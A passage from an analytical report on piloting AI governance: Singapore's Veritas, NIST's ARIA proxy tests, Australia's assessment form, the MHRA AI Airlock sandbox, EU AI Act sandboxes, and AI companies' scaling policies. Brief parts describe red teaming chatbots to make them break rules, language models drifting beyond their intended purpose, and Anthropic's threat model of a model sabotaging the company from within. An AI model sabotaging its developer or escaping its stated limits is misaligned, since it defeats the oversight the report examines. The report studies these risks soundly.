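Customer marketing was the only use case tested against all four principles, with different teams handling different principles. UOB, AXA and the consultancy Accenture covered ethics and accountability, while Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera covered transparency. Dividing the work by principle let each team examine its part in depth, but it was a poor way to find conflicts between principles. A team working on transparency had little reason to ask whether explaining a loan decision would expose another customer's data.

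The consortium also did not apply accountability to credit scoring in either phase, although people who are refused a loan clearly need someone to answer their complaints.

In 2022 the consortium planned further use cases and trials inside selected firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. MAS was also working with other Singaporean agencies to include the Veritas software in a testing framework for AI in general. The consortium grew from 25 members in May 2020 to 31 by June 2023, when it had also released a second version of the software for assessments under all four FEAT headings, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023).

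By then, generative AI, which writes text or makes images, had been advancing quickly since late 2022. This gave MAS a new problem, because a chatbot that advises customers has no approval rate to compare. MAS started another industry project, MindForge, which produced a practical handbook in March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the handbook as expressly building on FEAT.

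In October 2026 MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet the first expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. In the draft, MAS had asked firms to list their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. This approach works for chatbots as well as loan models, but it is less helpful than Veritas was for deciding whether a particular loan model is fair.

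MAS has kept the 2018 FEAT principles. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, it intended the guidelines to complement them. CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* calls FEAT the "conceptual foundation" for responsible AI use. Veritas produced methods and software for applying the principles, but there is no sign that it led MAS to rewrite them.

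### NIST's harmless stand-ins

The Veritas teams turned to simulations because their data was confidential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided confidential data from the start. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests chatbots on proxy scenarios, which are harmless tasks that stand in for risky ones. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks, according to the November 2025 pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

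In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot. NIST (2025) told testers that this task stood in for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the chatbot suggests recipes that fit a user's diet and preferences. This scenario represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, the chatbot gives travel advice, and the risk is that it will confidently state something false, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

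NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists consistent measurement and reuse among the advantages of proxies. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported that NIST also wanted risks that could arise in many industries. Using a proxy such as the ending of *Friends* also lets testers try as hard as they can to extract information without exposing anyone's medical records, and it lets NIST publish exactly what it asked.

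NIST could test each application in three ways. In model testing, it used a fixed script. For TV Spoilers, it asked about *Friends*, ruled out anything after a certain episode, and then asked about Chandler's love interests, a question that could elicit a spoiler without requesting one. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. In field testing, people used it roughly as they would at home.

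A chatbot could break the rules by revealing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. Counting both is a good feature of the design, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss television at all.

Seven annotators then reviewed 508 dialogues and made 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken a rule, answering "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. About 15 per cent of the judgements were undecided, even on subjects as simple as sitcoms and hamburgers. NIST also published a smaller calibrated set, with 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. Among the decided answers, 29 per cent were "yes" in the first set and 18 per cent in the second. The sets may cover different dialogues, so this difference does not show how much calibration changed the annotators' judgements.

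### What the ARIA scores mean

NIST combined the annotators' answers and the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

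NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful, because each was given a different task. The results therefore don't establish that application C is the riskiest, or that chatbots are worse at recipes than at travel. Application C may be a poor chatbot, or Meal Planner may be a hard task. To find out which, NIST would have to give the same application several tasks, or several applications the same task.

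The breakdown is another reason for caution, because in all three examples the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. Application C's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a script of eight prompts about a Fourth of July barbecue. Its scores were close to those of the other two applications when people used it, even when they were trying to break it.

The example scores also cover only validity and reliability, which in this pilot meant how far the output met the requirements of the intended use. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk lists this as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, privacy and fairness. TV Spoilers is a proxy for protecting private information, but application B's score of 4.29 measures validity and reliability, not privacy.

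The tasks also differ in how well they represent their risks. Pathfinder represents its risk closely, because a chatbot that invents a railway station is already stating a falsehood with confidence. TV Spoilers is a more doubtful test of whether a chatbot would leak customer records. A chatbot has probably learned the plot of *Friends* in training, because it is all over the internet, whereas customer records usually sit in a separate database with its own access controls. A chatbot that leaks every spoiler may therefore be unable to reach those records. Meal Planner seems the weakest match for its risk, harmful bias. Users tell the chatbot about a nut allergy and can see whether the meal plan avoids nuts, but people who suffer from bias often don't know which of their characteristics affected the answer.

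NIST was mainly using ARIA to test a method of measurement, so none of this makes it a bad pilot. Reva Schwartz of NIST told AFCEA, a professional association for communications and electronics specialists, that the programme was not designed for oversight or certification. The pilot showed that NIST could combine scripted tests, expert judgements and users' opinions in one score. It could not show whether a good score on a stand-in predicts good behaviour on the real risk, because that would require testing the same applications on both.

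NIST planned to change its method. In the pilot, it waited until testing had finished to decide which questions counted towards validity. In future it intends to do this during the design stage. It also wants to weight some answers more heavily and report the uncertainty in its scores. In September 2026 it followed up with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Australia's volunteers

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted a draft form for assessing AI projects against the country's AI Ethics Principles, which cover fairness, privacy, accountability and similar matters. From September to November 2024, staff from 21 federal agencies volunteered to use the form on real government projects they chose. One of the pilot's stated aims was to "stress test" the framework.

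The form had 11 sections. In the first three, officials described the project and rated its risks. If every rating was low, a senior official could approve the project and the assessment ended there. A medium or high rating led to eight more sections, including a legal review.

The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Two agencies accounted for 13 of them. Twenty-two assessments were of low-risk projects and stopped after section three, 14 went further, and the agencies did not say how far the other seven had gone. Only two projects were rated high-risk. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished or got through legal review.

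The pilot worked well for simple projects. About two-thirds of the 23 survey respondents said the form had revealed risks that existing procedures would have missed, and about 40 per cent said it had led to changes in the project. Most completed the form within five working days, but one assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials and the software supplier. The agency treated it as an outlier, but it may be a better guide to what a complicated project would need.

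The pilot also exposed a serious fault in the form. Rating the risks drew the most comments, and 43 per cent of responses named it as a difficulty. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* explains that officials had to rate risks after allowing for whatever they planned to do about them. This meant they had to judge the risk and their own remedy at the same time. Participants also said that officials "don't know what they don't know" about AI.

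This fault affected the pilot itself, because the risk rating decided which projects went on to the rest of the form. The agency acknowledges that officials may have rated some risky projects as low-risk because they did not recognise the dangers, in which case those projects would have skipped the sections written for them. The small number of high-risk ratings could mean that agencies had few risky projects, that they kept them out of the pilot, or that the form failed to identify them, and the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

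The agency offers other explanations. The pilot was too short for many projects, even after the agency extended it from two months to three. It was also voluntary, so more urgent work took priority. Few agencies used AI regularly, and many were wary of risky projects anyway.

The organisers had wanted to know whether high-risk projects needed a central body to oversee them. Because only two assessments were high-risk, they concluded that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence" for one. But two projects could hardly have provided strong evidence either way. The agency sensibly left room to reconsider if risky projects became more common, although they might be harder to count without central oversight.

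Several other parts of the process went untested. Nobody had completed the legal review, so feedback on it came mostly from people reading the form. No project changed enough during the three months to trigger the rules for reassessment.

The agency's recommendations mostly followed from what participants had found difficult:

- Make assessments of AI projects mandatory, with some flexibility for different agencies.
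- Rate the inherent risk, before any remedy, with clearer questions and more objective criteria.
- Clarify what the legal review should cover.
- Simplify other parts of the form and consult more experts.

The second change would probably do the most to bring hard cases into the full assessment. None of the four changes would alter the AI Ethics Principles. The agency says it was studying how officials completed the assessment rather than what they wrote in it, although their answers are where a missing or contradictory principle would be most likely to appear.

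### The European Commission's open call

The European Commission invited a wider range of participants than Australia did. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. They contained seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. They ended with a draft list of questions organisations could use to check their own systems. The Commission then asked anyone interested to try the list and report how well it worked.

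The trial ran from June to December 2019. Participants could fill in an online survey or share their experience on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The organisers also held in-depth interviews with selected organisations. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

Through an open call, a public body can learn whether a question makes sense to both a hospital and a software company, which it cannot learn from a single airport or loan model. But people who answer such a call probably care more about AI ethics than most, and their answers are hard to compare when they apply the list to different systems. The list was also for self-assessment, so a confident answer did not prove that the system was good.

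The expert group published the revised list in July 2020, along with an online version. The group kept the seven requirements but substantially changed how the list handled fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The draft had included a question under human oversight about whether an organisation had assessed its system's effect on these rights. In the revised list, the group told organisations to make that assessment before starting on the rest of the list, and gave sample questions for it.

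The expert group, MAS and the Australian agency all improved the tools for applying their principles but left the principles unchanged. The principles may have been sound, or so broad that almost no case could contradict them. But people who are given a form to try out will mostly comment on the form. HSBC's simulation came closest to testing a principle. The team traced how one attribute, nationality, affected the number of people refused a loan, and could then see that removing it to make lending fairer might leave foreign nationals worse off.

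## How do regulatory sandboxes pick their cases, and what do they miss?

Australian agencies chose which of their own projects to put through the government's draft form, and mostly chose low-risk ones. A regulatory sandbox adds a second choice. Companies decide whether to apply, and the regulator then chooses among the applicants. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published enough about its sandbox, the AI Airlock, for outsiders to follow both choices.

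Software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, counts as a medical device in Britain and must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These rules suit products that stay the same after sale, which AI products often don't. The Airlock uses real products to look for places where the rules are unclear, outdated or missing. This tests the rules themselves, which NITI Aayog's evaluation of Digi Yatra didn't quite do. MHRA concentrated on rules and guidance it has the power to change.

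### From about 40 applications to four finishers

The first call for applications to the AI Airlock opened on 23 September 2024 and closed two weeks later. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) records about 40 applications and breaks down 39 applicants by type. Thirty were firms with 50 staff or fewer, four were medium-sized firms, three were universities and two were large companies. MHRA suggests that small firms may be more willing to engage with regulatory problems, and that large companies and universities may have been unable to get internal approval in time. If so, the short deadline reduced the number of applications from large companies and universities.

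Every applicant had to be aiming for its product to be a medical device that uses AI. It also had to be a legal entity with the right to sell the product in the UK, and it had to commit to working with MHRA throughout the tests. The staff then applied four further criteria:

- The product could benefit patients.
- It was innovative, or a new application of something older.
- It presented a regulatory challenge.
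- The proposal was ready to be tried out.

The last criterion required a company to bring its own data and its own place to test, such as a computing environment or a hospital willing to run the product, unless it wanted only a round-table discussion.

Two members of the Airlock team reviewed each application separately. If they agreed, their decision stood, and if they disagreed, a group discussed the application. Reviewers also considered the type of technology, the regulatory question, and how much time the applicant and the Airlock team could spare. The team interviewed a shortlist of nine and chose five, but one applicant went into administration, a form of insolvency, and dropped out.

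Three of the four finishers worked with large language models, which generate text and are the technology behind chatbots. Only 31 per cent of the applications had used generative AI of any kind. The finishers and their questions were:

- Philips, the only large company among them, studied whether a language model could write realistic radiology reports for use as test data, and whether another model could check them.
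- AutoMedica studied how to stop a model inventing answers to clinical questions.
- OncoFlow studied how to explain the output of a tool that summarises cancer patients' records and matches them with treatment guidelines.
- Newton's Tree studied how to monitor other companies' radiology AI while hospitals use it.

### The question that dropped out

Applicants had most often asked whether their product counted as a medical device at all, a question that was not among these. Regulators call this borderline classification. An app that explains what cholesterol is may be general education, while one that interprets a patient's blood test may be a device. The answer determines whether the company has to meet the device rules, so it comes before questions about how to meet them.

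Three of the four participants that finished had said they wanted to explore it. According to MHRA, the team lacked the time and staff to cover so many problems, knew that other regulatory partners would examine this one in more depth, and preferred problems that nobody had explored. These are sensible reasons for a team that designated its first cohort in November and finished testing in March. But as a result, the pilot mostly examined how the rules apply to products already assumed to be covered by them.

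The demand for readiness can't be the main reason the question was left out, because three companies that were ready had wanted to work on it. MHRA left it out when it chose the problems, after it had chosen the companies. Readers can't tell from the list of finishers alone that the most common problem was missing, so the published account of the applications is one of the most useful parts of the pilot.

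The entry conditions also excluded companies hoping to stay outside the device rules. A company selling a health chatbot as a wellness product, for example, could not truthfully say that it was aiming to make a medical device, and it would have had little reason to invite the regulator in. Yet such companies have the most to gain from a loose definition of "medical purpose". A process that starts with an application will miss them, just as it misses the claimants who give up on the benefits office's online form.

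### What ready companies could show

MHRA commissioned a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae to evaluate the pilot. The team watched meetings and workshops and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. In MHRA's summary of the findings, participants considered the selection fair and understood why it had stressed "Airlock readiness". The chosen companies were already well advanced in their thinking and would have welcomed more ambitious projects if they'd had more time. The short schedule pushed everyone towards the feasible parts of each problem.

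The evaluators also described a tension between working closely with particular companies and producing lessons for everyone else. AutoMedica's test is a good example. Its product, SmartGuideline, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and a language model answers from them. The documents were guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England. In a test with 436 medical questions, a baseline model made up information 23 times and SmartGuideline never did.

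That is a large difference, but zero errors in a sample doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 436 questions is (1 − *p*)^436. This chance stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 0.7 per cent, so the result is compatible with roughly one invented answer in every 150. Staff at a busy hospital could ask 150 questions in a day. The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for questions that the guidelines don't cover.

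Based on this result and a workshop discussion, MHRA recommended that its guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation. It sensibly added that developers who make this change should test for other errors, because a system that invents less information may also omit more. The recommendation covers a whole class of products but is based largely on one, from a company that had already built the remedy. MHRA acknowledges that it had no time to test whether the approach works with other AI models. Most of the clinicians who tried SmartGuideline were trainees, and more experienced doctors might have used it differently.

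The other projects had similar limits. Philips assessed how well its synthetic reports were written, but time ran out before anyone checked the clinical accuracy of the summaries its product makes. Newton's Tree reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found signs that clinicians at one of them relied too heavily on the AI. MHRA warns that the results may not hold at other hospitals.

MHRA's team also did not review the companies' technical files, some of which did not exist yet, and had no access to the data used in the tests. MHRA defends this by saying that the Airlock was meant to identify regulatory problems, not to decide whether products complied. That defence is convincing for a finding such as "the guidance does not define good synthetic data", which anyone can check by reading the guidance, but less convincing for a claim that a particular safeguard is effective, because that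 depends on data only the company has seen.

### Several products for each question

For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products. It grouped them under three regulatory questions, so that each had at least two products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says the pilot had identified all three questions as critical and unresolved.

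MHRA did not announce these questions to applicants, however. In its call, *CLOSED AI Airlock Phase 2 application*, it asked for up to four candidates covering "a wide range of regulatory issues". The accompanying form, *AI Airlock Phase 2*, had 22 tick-boxes, including borderline products, bias, cyber security and "other". The agency then selected a portfolio, judging the products as a set as well as individually. Companies still proposed the problems, but MHRA now had a reason to choose two products if each would help it understand the other.

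It also created two levels of participation. Three products went through tests on data as well as a workshop, and four took part only in a workshop. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* describes them:

| Regulatory question | Tests and workshop | Workshop only |
|---|---|---|
| How can a product stay within its intended purpose? | TORTUS, which writes up clinical consultations | Numan's system, which explains blood test results to patients |
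| How should developers measure the performance of AI diagnostics? | PANProfiler Colorectal, which examines tissue slides for a marker that guides bowel cancer treatment | Octopath, which analyses cancer slides |
| How should developers monitor and update a product after launch? | NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which summarises hospital stays | Eye2Gene, for genetic eye disease, and DeepX AI, for skin lesions |

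The first row reintroduced much of the question the pilot had dropped. A product's intended purpose is what its maker says it is for, and it determines whether the product is a medical device and how strictly it is regulated. TORTUS currently produces notes, which puts it in Class I, the lowest risk class. If it began to suggest diagnoses, it could move to Class IIa, which has heavier requirements. Numan's project directly addressed when wellness support becomes regulated medical use.

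TORTUS was a hard case. Testers found signs of possible out-of-scope content in about 39 per cent of real-world notes without active safeguards and about 20 per cent with them, although nobody had programmed the product to do more than write notes. The MHRA concluded that a language model can drift beyond its stated purpose through its own behaviour, and that a disclaimer doesn't prevent this. Its expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device before it goes on sale.

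Testing in both controlled and real-world conditions also changed the result. One of TORTUS's safeguards, which removes invented content, worked in both. Another, which blocks users' attempts to manipulate the model, greatly reduced drift in the controlled tests but made no significant difference in real-world conditions, because real users weren't trying to manipulate anything. If MHRA had accepted only the controlled tests, it would have credited the second safeguard with solving a problem that mostly had another cause.

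When participants in Numan's workshop discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of a product's claims. When they looked at concrete products, they relied far more on what the product did and how people would use it. General diet advice seemed to them like wellness, but their view changed once the software explained a particular patient's results, retained earlier ones and did so as part of a clinical service. Together, these features made the product seem like a medical device, even though each might look harmless by itself.

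This is unusually direct evidence for testing rules on cases, because the same people reached different judgements once they considered a specific case. It doesn't prove their second judgement was right. Participants also remained unsure what counts as a diagnosis. Telling a patient that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia is more clearly diagnostic than telling them their haemoglobin is low, but either may lead them to buy iron tablets.

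### What the comparison added

Having several products per question helped most with the third row of the table, on when a change to a device is significant enough to need a new assessment. DeepX AI's developers were exploring whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming the software's output, which could alter the risk considerably without any change to the underlying language model. For Safe Summarisation, a new language model might be a minor change if it came from the same family as the old one and reasoned in a similar way. MHRA concluded that nobody can judge a change from its technical type alone. With only one product, regulators might have decided that replacing the model is significant and that adjusting the workflow is not.

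Comparing the products also showed that a single threshold for acceptable performance would have worked badly for all of them. A developer with many patients can detect a fall in accuracy too small to affect anyone's care. Eye2Gene has the opposite problem, because few people have the diseases it looks for and genetic tests often fail to confirm who has them. DeepX AI added that good average accuracy can hide worse results for people with darker skin.

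Octopath raised a different problem with measuring accuracy. Its developers reported that it found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that chemical staining supported many of the extra findings. If the staining is right, scoring the software by its agreement with pathologists would penalise it for correctly identifying cells they had missed. PANProfiler's developers likewise argued that agreement with an existing test differs from accuracy when that test is imperfect. These two products show that a claim of accuracy needs to state what the software was compared with, though they don't settle how to evaluate every AI diagnostic.

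Some of MHRA's broader conclusions rest on weaker evidence. For example, it says human oversight should not count as a fixed safety control because people check less carefully once they trust a product. Workshop participants predicted this about TORTUS users because the product was so precise, and the pilot's finding of over-reliance at one hospital makes the prediction more plausible. But neither phase followed a group of users long enough to measure how much their checking declined.

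The choice of applicants partly explains this gap. In phase 2, 68 per cent of applications were for operational prototypes or products in pre-clinical studies, and only 14 per cent were for products already on the market. Small firms again submitted most of the applications (76 per cent). Companies still had to pay for their own tests and supply their own data. The workshop-only places allowed less developed products to take part, but workshops cannot show how people behave after a year of use. MHRA's "real-world" tests also used retrospective or synthetic data and did not affect anyone's treatment.

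Woodnewton, a research agency, independently evaluated phase 2. According to MHRA's summary, participants praised the open discussion, though some found the workshops too theoretical, unevenly run or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. Technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months, and many people wanted more involvement from patients and clinicians. The most consistent request was for clearer guidance and policy that would apply to the whole system. One stakeholder said the real value would come when MHRA had translated the lessons "into guidance and regulation".

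Part of this is now under way. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, which had drawn on the Airlock. In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA promises draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on how to decide whether AI products are devices and which class they belong to. The consultation will come more than two years after applicants to the pilot named the first question as their most common problem. It follows the commission's first recommendation, so it's impossible to say how much credit the Airlock deserves.

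### When the authority sets the topic

For its third phase, MHRA announced the topic along with the call for applications. Applicants must address post-market surveillance (monitoring devices after they go on sale) and the oversight of devices throughout their working lives. Participants in the pilot had asked for something similar, telling the Nottingham evaluators that a shared focus would let a whole cohort concentrate on closely related problems. MHRA's *AI Airlock* also invites a broader range of applicants, including academics and developers of related products who want to propose solutions. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the health department is providing £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. This funding should allow longer tests.

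On 23 November 2026 MHRA and NICE also opened a sandbox for AI in mental health. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It notes that some of these chatbots may be medical devices and others may not, so the authorities again face the borderline question. Here they started from something the public was already doing, but they will still depend on developers to apply, and the makers of general chatbots may see no need to.

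Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has relied more on applicants. Its sandbox for responsible AI began taking projects in 2021. Projects had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, gain clearly from taking part, and fall under the authority's supervision. Datatilsynet also wanted a mix of large and small organisations from the public and private sectors. The first group included the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would remain on sick leave. A call aimed at start-ups would have missed this case, in which citizens have little choice about dealing with the agency that holds their data.

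A sandbox with only a few places has to trade variety against depth. Four unrelated projects may reveal four unrelated problems, leaving the regulator without a second case to check any of them against. If all four share a topic, the regulator can compare them but has to leave other topics for later. MHRA's second phase was a compromise between the two, and it may be the best of the three designs for an authority that doesn't yet know which of its rules are weakest. Once the authority knows that, a single topic makes more sense.

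Utah went furthest towards choosing the topic itself. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product. The office made mental health its first area of study. In 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 452, under which suppliers of mental health chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI. The law also restricts advertising in the chats and the sale and sharing of users' personal health information and messages. A supplier that documents its safety testing and follows a written policy can use this as a defence against some claims.

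The law covers suppliers that never approached the office, an important advantage over a sandbox report addressed to its own participants. Starting with a topic probably made this easier, because the office could look at the whole market, not only the companies that applied. The law followed a trial, but that doesn't prove the trial produced it. Public concern about chatbots was growing anyway, and legislators can regulate without a sandbox. The narrow focus also left open whether the same duties would suit a chatbot that gives legal or financial advice.

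### Selection under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for how sandboxes select participants. As adopted in 2024, it required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. Sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets the eligibility and selection criteria, which must be transparent and fair. Authorities have three months to tell applicants their decision. Small firms and start-ups get priority access if they meet the criteria, and normally pay nothing.

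The Act leaves the detailed criteria to implementing rules from the European Commission, and its own requirements are mainly about fairness to applicants. They prohibit practices such as favouring a national champion or keeping the reasons for a decision secret. They don't ensure that the chosen systems will seriously test the Act, so an authority could treat every applicant impartially and still end up with careful start-ups whose products raise few difficult questions. Giving small firms priority could make this more likely, since in Britain they submitted about three-quarters of the applications without any priority.

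The Act gives companies with legal worries a reason to apply. Participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines for infringing the Act, although they remain liable for harm to others. The Airlock's main attractions were expert advice, a better understanding of the rules and some publicity. Protection from fines might attract harder cases than advice alone would. It could also attract companies that mainly want the protection, so authorities need to check what an applicant would be testing.

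When a project ends, the authority writes an exit report, but it can publish the report only if the provider agrees. Providers will probably agree more readily when a project went well, so the published reports may overrepresent successes. The Act partly compensates by requiring authorities to report every year on incidents and lessons learned, which could include failures without naming anyone.

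### Do sandboxes attract only willing companies?

Critics of sandboxes object that the companies that volunteer are the ones least in need of supervision. Evidence from the Airlock partly supports this. According to MHRA's summary of the Nottingham evaluation, many of its pilot candidates shared a strong commitment to safety and wanted to help shape future regulation. They also hoped to gain legitimacy, and several reported a higher public profile afterwards. Joining would have been against the interests of a company that cuts corners or has decided that the regulator has no authority over its chatbot.

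MHRA's reply is essentially that it wanted to find weaknesses in the rules, not catch anybody breaking them. A cooperative company that doesn't fear punishment is useful for this because it will admit to being confused, show the regulator awkward results and spend months on a question that has no commercial value yet. One candidate told the evaluators that regulators usually paraphrase the law in their guidance, whereas in the Airlock they could "venture into the grey".

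The reply is strongest when rules are vague or missing. If a careful company with expert help cannot tell what a rule requires, a careless one is unlikely to do better, so the finding probably applies well beyond the volunteers. TORTUS is a good example. Its developers had a strong incentive to keep their product within its stated purpose, yet they found possible lapses in a fifth of the notes even with their safeguards on.

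Favourable results generalise less well to other companies than unfavourable ones. When a willing company follows a rule without difficulty, MHRA learns that compliance is possible for a company that has its data in order and meets the regulator every week. It learns little about what the rule would cost a reluctant company, or how such a company might get round it. Datatilsynet's wish for variety and MHRA's wider call for phase 3 bring in different kinds of company, but only those that volunteer. To learn about the rest, a regulator has to use powers that don't depend on an application, such as inspections, complaints and compulsory incident reports. MHRA already receives incident reports about medical devices, though it found that manufacturers and users make too little use of the system.

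## Which first cases do AI companies use to test their own policies?

AI companies also write general rules for themselves, and often learn what the rules mean only when they have to apply them to a particular model, product or sale. They seldom call this a pilot. No outsider picks the case, and the company that applies the rule can also rewrite it.

### Weapons risk came first

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks from AI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted a similar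 policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI both first activated stricter safeguards in 2025 because of weapons risk. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, because of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, because of biological and chemical weapons.

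Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had established that its model was over the threshold. Anthropic explained that its policy required the safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and that it could also err on the side of caution. The company had anticipated this with its previous model and started preparing then, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent also called the step precautionary, because the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

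Anthropic called its stricter safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Filters blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content and were not meant to address harms unrelated to weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control required two people to authorise access to the weights.

Weapons came first partly because Anthropic had changed its thresholds. The 2023 policy also had a threshold for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that autonomy at the level it first had in mind didn't need ASL-3. That conclusion may well be right, but the change removed autonomy as a candidate for the first case.

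Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under it. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to withstand. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned from the weapons case that the danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would hardly change that. The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research. For those, Anthropic argued separately that the danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on theft.

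### What the companies learned about thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the policy had led it to build better filters and that ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed one, and that it could use this to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory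 trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

Uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to act on its own because its policy required evidence of safety. It was much less useful for persuading others, since a rival or a legislature has little reason to follow when one company's threshold triggers safeguards "to be on the safe side."

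The company had already found smaller faults in the policy's first year. It had run one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In response, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. This change makes the policy less likely to miss a danger that nobody had written a test for, but it leaves more to the judgement of the company whose product is at stake.

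The trouble with thresholds also arose outside weapons. In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an early threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The lesson about ambiguous evidence therefore held in a second, very different domain, which supports it better than the weapons case alone.

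### What the weapons case left untested

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when ASL-3 began, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The weapons case did not test whether Anthropic would stop rather than release a model without those safeguards, because it had them ready and could afford them.

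Anthropic expected that choice to be harder at higher levels. Its February 2026 review cited a report by the research organisation RAND that said security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor. Someone who looked only at the 2025 episode would have concluded that the if-then design worked.

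The case was fairly simple in other ways too. Hardly anyone disputes that mass-casualty weapons are bad, so nobody had to weigh competing values. The danger came from outsiders misusing a product, and a company can reduce that danger by filtering the product's answers. Those filters can't stop a model that causes harm inside the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how far the 2025 safeguards carried over. It took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. The table summarises its thresholds and Anthropic's own plans for each.

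| Threshold | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
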